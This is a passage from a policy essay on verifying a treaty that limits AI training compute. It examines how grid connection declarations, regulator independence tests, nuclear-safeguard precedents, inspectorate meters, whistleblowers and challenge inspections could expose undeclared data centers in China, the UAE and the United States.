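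This would also make checks based only on trade reveal more about the United States than about China. The United States was the largest importer of these transformers in 2019, so foreign suppliers know a good deal about new American substations. Most of the equivalent information about China would be held by Chinese suppliers. American negotiators would probably notice this difference.

China depends more on foreign suppliers for AI chips than for transformers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. This suggests that records from chip and memory makers would reveal more about China than transformer records would.

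But computing power equal to a small share of Nvidia's output can still matter under a treaty. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's. If Colossus 2 used only B200s, as assumed earlier, Horinger would have about 70,000 H100-equivalents and could reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP in under six months. Horinger runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, so Nvidia's sales records wouldn't cover it. Trade records therefore can't rule out a treaty-breaking site in China, even if all smuggling stopped.

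Extending supplier reports to domestic sales would close this gap in principle. Inspectors could visit transformer factories, where engineers test each large unit before it leaves, and compare the test logs with the reported deliveries. The Additional Protocol is a partial precedent, because it requires states to declare the scale of certain manufacturing activities at home. Scher and colleagues propose halting chip production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor. No one would shut down a country's transformer factories on those grounds, because its grid depends on them.

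Without that threat, domestic reports would be only as reliable as the government that collected them. Trade records offer the strongest check on countries that import both their chips and their heavy electrical equipment, such as many of those now building data centers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. Their suppliers could also refuse to sell to a state that would not declare its connections, though China could keep building with Chinese equipment.

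## Holding states without an independent grid regulator to the duty

Inspectors can trust a utility's records more when the government can't order the utility to change them. An independent grid regulator gives some protection against this, because it keeps its own files on the network and neither the government nor the utility can direct its decisions. In many countries a ministry regulates the grid instead, and the government may also own the utility. The treaty couldn't leave those countries out, since China is one of them.

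### How to test for independence

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, scores the way countries set up their regulators. Koske, Naru and colleagues (2016), in *Regulatory Management Practices in OECD Countries*, published the questions and the score for each answer. Six of them would be useful to a treaty:

| Question | Best answer | Worst answer | What the OECD counts it as |
|---|---|---|---|
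| Can the government give instructions on individual decisions? | No | Yes, without publishing them | Independence |
| Who appoints the head? | Parliament | A single government body | Independence |
| Who can dismiss the head? | A court | The government | Independence |
| Who pays? | No dominant source | Over 70% from the government or from the industry | Independence |
| Can the regulator compel companies to supply data? | Yes | No | Scope of action |
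| Must it publish its decisions? | Yes | No | Accountability |

Each answer scores from 0 (best) to 6 (worst), and the independence score is the average of the scores for three groups of questions, on relations with the government, staff and budget. This averaging can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a regulator has the best possible answers except that one minister appoints its head, can dismiss the head, and decides after four years whether to renew the appointment. Those three answers score 6 each. Since there are seven staff questions, the staff score is 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6, and the independence score is a third of that, about 0.9. That is an excellent score, yet the minister could remove a head who reported a secret data center. A treaty should therefore apply the tests one by one and ignore the average.

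The funding test seems too strict for this purpose. CEER's *How NRA independence is safeguarded as NRA competences keep expanding* (2024), a survey by the Council of European Energy Regulators, found that the state budget funds 9 of 29 national regulators, a levy on the industry funds 11, and a mixture funds the other 9. The 20 regulators funded by only one of these sources would probably get the worst score. But a levy fixed by law is fairly safe. For a treaty, it matters most whether the government could cut the regulator's money after an unwelcome report.

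In 25 of the 29 countries in CEER's figures, the regulator can't take political instructions on any of its tasks, including new ones. A duty to compile treaty declarations would presumably be protected too, but it might come without funding. During the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, 22 of these regulators took on emergency work that substantially increased their workload, and 9 of them received no extra staff or funds. CEER admits only independent regulators as members, so its figures are more favorable than those from a worldwide survey would be.

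Elsewhere, independence is less common. *Global Electricity Regulatory Index (GERI) 2022*, a World Bank report by Rana, Ngulube and Foster (2022), gives an average score of only 29% for regulators' independence from stakeholders. In the OECD's *Governance of sector regulators*, energy regulators in OECD countries averaged 4.36 out of 6 in 2023 (6 is best, reversing the older scale), the same as in 2018. Across all the sectors it covers, independent panels help to nominate the leaders of only 46% of regulators. A treaty that accepted declarations only from states with a fully independent regulator would have few members.

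### Openness and the ability to collect data

A country can have an independent regulator, open records or a government able to collect data without having the other two. The Netherlands has an independent energy regulator, yet many of its largest data centers left crucial fields blank in their reports to the EU scheme. In the United States, anyone can read many of the permits and utility filings for a new data center, but a court stopped the federal government from surveying cryptocurrency mines. China's government can get almost any figure from its grid companies, but the public sees little of this data.

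A declaration depends mostly on the state's ability to collect data, because it can't report connections it doesn't know about. The regulator's independence matters when the state wants to withhold what it knows. Open records help outsiders, including journalists and researchers, notice omissions.

### China, the United Arab Emirates and the United States

China fails most of the independence tests. The National Energy Administration oversees the grid and belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning body. From 2003 to 2013 China had a separate electricity regulator, but it also answered to the central government, which then merged it into the Administration. The state owns State Grid, which supplies most of the country, and the Communist Party chooses its top executives. The same leadership could therefore tell both the regulator and the utility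 to leave a site out of the declaration.

Beijing's information may still have gaps. In western Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has its Horinger data center, a company owned by the regional government runs the power grid. Regions compete for data centers, and some may be slow to tell the central government about every project.

In the United Arab Emirates, individual emirates run most of the electricity system. Abu Dhabi's Department of Energy, which is part of the emirate's government, makes policy and regulates the utilities. Dubai's government owns most of the main utility there. Only a handful of companies supply the whole country, so officials could compile an honest list quickly. But the chairman of G42, the company behind a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, is the ruler's brother. An official who wanted to report something G42 preferred to keep quiet would have little protection.

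The United States is harder to classify. The OECD's *Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* reports ratings for 2013 and 2018 that cover every member country except the United States. The president appoints the members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) with the Senate's consent and, under the 1977 law that created it, can dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. But President Trump has dismissed similarly protected members of other agencies, and in 2025 he ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review.

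FERC has acted somewhat independently of the government on large loads. The Energy Secretary had proposed a single national rule, but on 18 June 2026, seven weeks after his deadline, FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their own rules and gave them 60 days to respond. The Department of Energy (2026) welcomed the orders. FERC had never before claimed authority over the connection of retail customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

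These orders still leave large gaps. They affect more than 30 states, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They don't cover most of Texas. They also don't cover the Pacific Northwest, which has no regional operator, as Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads* points out.

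About 3,000 utilities supply electricity in the United States. To hide a data center on the public grid, the federal government would need a utility to stay silent, and probably a regional operator and a state regulator too. Accidental omissions are much more likely. If 2% of utilities failed to report, the declaration would leave out the customers of 60 utilities, and a foreign inspector couldn't tell whether any of those omissions was deliberate. The Energy Information Administration already collects annual sales figures from nearly all utilities. Adding a list of large connections to that form, with the usual period for public comment, would probably be the simplest way to fill the gap.

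### The argument that such declarations are worthless

A skeptic might argue as follows:

1. A declaration is only as reliable as the body that compiles it.
2. Without an independent regulator, the government controls that body and the utility.
3. A government that wants to hide a site can therefore make the declaration and the utility's records agree.
4. Inspectors have nothing else to compare them with.
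5. A false declaration would therefore look the same as a true one, and neither tells inspectors anything.

The claim about control is largely right for China and the United Arab Emirates. It may also apply to military sites in countries with excellent regulators, since governments can use secrecy laws to keep regulators out. A utility could make the records agree, but this would take a lot of work, because it would have to keep a second, false set of readings for years.

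The weakest premise is that inspectors have nothing else to compare the records with. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is hiding a large site. An honest state and a cheating one would both submit a list that looked complete, so the list shouldn't change the outsider's estimate. If inspectors then run independent checks that would find a hidden site 60% of the time, and find nothing, the estimate should fall to about 4%. The whole drop comes from the checks, as the skeptic would expect, but several of the checks need the list. For example, inspectors can't say that 90 megawatts at a substation are unexplained until the state has told them which large customers the substation supplies.

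A false declaration is also a violation in itself. If a state leaves a 100-megawatt data center off its list, inspectors only have to show that the site exists and can draw more power than the threshold. Without the duty to declare, accusers would have to prove that someone used the site for banned training.

### Nuclear accounts come from governments too

The strongest reply to the skeptic is that nuclear safeguards have never required an independent regulator. The office that keeps a country's nuclear accounts is usually part of its government. Operators measure what they receive, ship and hold. The state passes their figures to the IAEA, normally within 30 days of the end of the month in which a change took place. At least once every year or so, the operator of a major plant takes a complete inventory and works out:

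material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

This calculation works like the substation check, with kilograms in place of megawatts. Small differences are normal, since no scale is perfect and some material sticks to pipes. IAEA inspectors then count containers, weigh some of them, check the agency's seals and take samples for its own laboratory. They start from the state's figures but draw their own conclusions.

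Under the standard agreement, when the IAEA decides how much inspection a state needs, it must consider how independent the plant operators are of the state's accounting system. It does not have to consider whether the accountants are independent of the government. An equivalent rule for electricity would be that the office compiling the declaration should be separate from the utility, which China could arrange without changing its political system.

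Two regional bodies add another layer of oversight. Euratom covers civil nuclear material in the European Union, and operators there report directly to the European Commission, which has its own inspectors. A national government that wanted to alter the figures would have to persuade the company to lie to the Commission. The Commission can also punish companies, with penalties that range from a warning to taking away their nuclear material. In 1990 it placed a fuel manufacturer in Lingen, Germany, under outside administration for four months.

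Argentina and Brazil set up the other body, ABACC, in 1991, after years of suspecting each other's nuclear programs. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, so neither has to trust the other's regulator. The IAEA also carries out its own verification.

A similar arrangement might suit countries that share a power grid. Utilities could report to a regional office staffed by engineers from all the member countries. These countries already have to exchange some operating data to keep the grid running.

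### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

Experience with nuclear safeguards shows that inspectors can work with a government's accounts of what it has declared, but it gives much less assurance about what the government has left out. Iraq kept its accounts in fairly good order while it was building an undeclared enrichment plant. The main purpose of a list of electrical connections would be to expose that kind of omission.

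IAEA inspectors can also measure the material themselves at every declared plant, and no grid inspectorate has yet been given a comparable right. An AI inspectorate that had to accept the utility's readings, without installing its own meters, would be like an IAEA that checked the operator's records but never measured the material.

Euratom and ABACC worked in favorable conditions. Euratom's members are allies with free courts and newspapers. Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian rule and begun visiting each other's nuclear sites before they founded ABACC. Their relations were already improving, so ABACC is little evidence that mutual inspection could create trust between the United States and China. The United States and China are also recognized nuclear powers, which have never had to accept full safeguards.

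### What could take a regulator's place

An inspectorate could use several other sources. Each requires something different from the state:

| Substitute | What the state has to allow | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reports straight from the utility | A law that permits them and protects the staff | Sites that a ministry lost or removed |
| The inspectorate's own meters | Access to substations and permanent equipment | Power that no declared site accounts for |
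| Records of neighboring grid operators | Nothing new, if the grids are already linked | False figures for imports and exports |
| Lenders and foreign contractors | Contracts that permit disclosure | The size, place and owner of a project |
| National technical means | No interference | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines |
| Whistleblowers | A safe way to report or leave | The purpose of a site |
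| Short-notice visits | Visas and quick entry | What is in the building |

**Direct reports from the utility** would follow Euratom's arrangement and would help where the utility is private or the ministry is careless. If the government appoints the utility's managers, a direct report adds a second signature but little independent information. The state would also have to change some laws. China, for example, restricts the export of data it considers important, and a national map of large loads would almost certainly qualify.

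Meters owned by the inspectorate come closest to replacing a regulator, because the evidence no longer depends on the utility's honesty. They are also the most demanding option for the state. A government that promised accurate declarations but refused the meters would need to explain why.

**Neighboring operators** record the power that crosses each border. Their figures can show that a country has misstated its imports, which would upset the national energy balance, but not where the power went. They can also notice when a large load suddenly switches off, since this slightly raises the frequency across every grid that runs in step with it. If a 10,000-megawatt imbalance moves the frequency by one hertz, losing a 1,000-megawatt load would raise it by 0.1 hertz. Losing a 100-megawatt load would raise it by 0.01 hertz, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Neighbors' data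 would be more useful for the United Arab Emirates, which is connected to a shared Gulf grid, than for China, whose cross-border trade is tiny compared with its consumption.

**Lenders and contractors** know a lot about the projects they work on. A bank that finances a data center will usually want an engineer's report on whether the site has a firm supply of power. The treaty could require banks and engineering firms in member states to report projects above the threshold in any country. This would help in countries that rely on foreign money and expertise, but it would be almost useless for a project that a Chinese state bank finances and a Chinese company builds. Few proposals have explored this. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight, and only two include financial intelligence of any kind.

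**National technical means** require the least cooperation. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues would bar members from interfering with each other's satellites and sensors or deliberately concealing things from them. Rivals have long made such promises to each other, but wider treaties almost never include them. In the Uppsala University database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in treaties between two parties. Satellites work best for sites above about 10 megawatts. Most countries don't have good satellites, so they would have to buy images or rely on what the United States and China chose to share.

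**Whistleblowers** could reveal a site's purpose, which neither a meter nor a satellite can do reliably. Article X would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report an undeclared data center, along with their families. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement silencing them and require members to offer them asylum and safe passage. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear safeguards have no such protections. They considered suggesting rewards, but some governments might see these as paying citizens to betray their country.

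How much this would help depends on how afraid people are to report. Suppose 200 people know that a substation feeds a secret site, including control room staff, maintenance crews and construction workers. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 18%. The lower figure may be more realistic in a country that punishes informants' relatives, and a promise of asylum is little use to someone who can't get a passport.

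**Short-notice visits** can settle many of the questions the other sources raise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable today, but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an auditing framework whose strictest level combines surprise inspections with hardware tests and is not yet feasible. Checking a connection is far simpler, since inspectors mainly need to see whether a building contains servers.

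It should also be easier to find staff for this work than for AI audits. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Most substation inspectors could be power engineers, whose salaries are much closer to what an inspectorate could pay.

In a country like the United Arab Emirates, meters and visits could probably make up for the lack of an independent regulator if the government accepted both. In China, the inspectorate would depend more on satellites and on other members' intelligence services, because foreign lenders, contractors and neighbors know less about its grid.

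### From a mismatch to a finding

Suppose the inspectorate's meters show 90 megawatts at a substation that no declared site accounts for. The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't deal with electrical connections, but its procedure for suspected violations could apply:

1. A member state raises the concern. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.
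2. If the explanation isn't convincing, the Executive Council can ask the technical body for more documents or hold closed meetings of experts.
3. The Council can call a challenge inspection. The state must give access to the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave.
4. The Council decides whether the state broke the agreement. It can then demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, which in the worst case include military strikes.

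The state's explanation should resolve most mismatches. The utility might have moved a town to another substation, or a factory might have expanded without telling anyone. In those cases the state would send the switching log or the amended contract, and the inspectorate would correct its list.

The questions would also warn a state that is hiding something. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 64,000 H100s in 8,000 servers. If the state took five days to answer and the inspectors arrived a day later, workers would have to remove about 55 servers an hour, day and night, to empty the building. A determined government could perhaps do this, though it could hardly remove the chillers, transformers and cabling as well. The treaty should therefore let the inspectorate skip the questions when delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, as the Additional Protocol does for complementary access.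 An undeclared connection would also remain a violation after the chips were removed.

### Who can order an inspection

There are two versions of Article X. The version by Scher and colleagues requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory or an ally's. The version on the website If Anyone Builds It requires only a majority. On a council of two, that would still mean both members, but on a council of five, three other members could send inspectors to China or the United States over that country's objections. Both versions let the inspected state approve the inspectors, which could cause delays unless lists of approved inspectors were ready beforehand.

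The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections much harder to block. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. Even so, no member is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that states don't use such rights against suspects backed by a great power. States also have reason to hold back because an accusation may expose an intelligence source, and inspectors who find nothing will have helped the accused. The threat of an inspection may also have deterred some violations, but no one can tell from the record how many.

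After chemical attacks in Syria, for example, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention relied on special investigation teams instead of a challenge inspection. Russia, Syria's ally, opposed much of this work. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 over attacks that had taken place four years earlier.

The automatic inspections that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would not require anyone to make an accusation. Electricity readings would suit them better than most evidence because a numerical threshold can trigger an inspection. The treaty might require a visit whenever the unexplained power at a substation exceeded both 20 megawatts and three standard deviations for a month. In the earlier example of a country with 350 large substations, random errors alone exceed three standard deviations about six times a year. Visits triggered by these errors would leave at least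 14 of the 20 challenge inspections that both versions of Article X allow in each state per year.

But the limit of 20 is the same for every state, whatever its size. China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than 30 times as much as the country in the example. If it had proportionally more substations, random error would produce around 200 false alarms a year and use up the limit by early February. The limit should rise with a country's electricity use, or visits to substations should not count toward it. Several hundred brief visits a year would not be unreasonable, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

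### Making chips depend on declarations

Penalties are slow and need political agreement, so offering states something they want in return for accurate declarations may work better. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to other members and refuse sales to anyone else. They would not approve sales of chipmaking equipment by default, even to other members, because a factory can keep producing chips for many years after its country leaves the agreement.

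This rewards a state for joining, but not for declaring its sites accurately. A treaty with a list of connections could also let suppliers ship chips only to declared sites with enough power to run them. A 100-megawatt site can power about 47,000 B200s, so an order for 80,000 would prompt questions. If the inspectorate found an undeclared site, members could first stop shipments to its owner, then to the whole country.

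The threat would take time to work, because a state would keep the chips it already had. If chips lasted five years and the state had bought the same number each year, stopping sales would reduce its computing capacity by a fifth in the first year. A developer could also have chips delivered to a declared site and move them later, so the rule would need the chip register as well.

The United Arab Emirates would be very exposed to such a threat because it makes no advanced AI chips. China makes some, but not nearly enough to replace what Nvidia could sell it. American export controls now limit those sales, so easier access to foreign chips could give Beijing a reason to join and to keep its declarations accurate. The United States depends on Taiwan to make its chips and on South Korea for much of their memory, but both rely on American military protection, and it's hard to imagine either refusing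 to supply American companies because Washington had left a data center off a list.

### When the violator is a great power

No procedure in the draft could force the United States or China to accept a finding against it. Each can block the Executive Council's decisions as long as they require consensus, and each has a veto in the UN Security Council. Sanctions on either would also hurt the countries that imposed them. The draft's last resort, a military strike, would mean attacking a nuclear power.

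The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is probably a better guide to what would happen between them. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither side needed a neutral body or an independent regulator in the other country. Each accepted the other's inspectors because it wanted to station its own. In the Uppsala database, 95% of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties rely on this kind of mutual inspection.

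The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow something similar. It lets the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, and it requires the technical body to give both countries everything it receives, unfiltered. The two countries could add an exchange of engineers, with a few dozen Americans stationed at Chinese grid control centers and as many Chinese at American ones. This would be awkward in the United States, where several regional operators and many utilities would have to host the Chinese engineers.

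Mutual inspection makes cheating easier to detect but doesn't provide a way to punish it. The inspections under the 1987 treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and Russia denied it. Five years of complaints and sanctions didn't change Russia's position, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. If China or the United States hid a large data center, the other would probably face the same choice between tolerating the violation and giving up the treaty.
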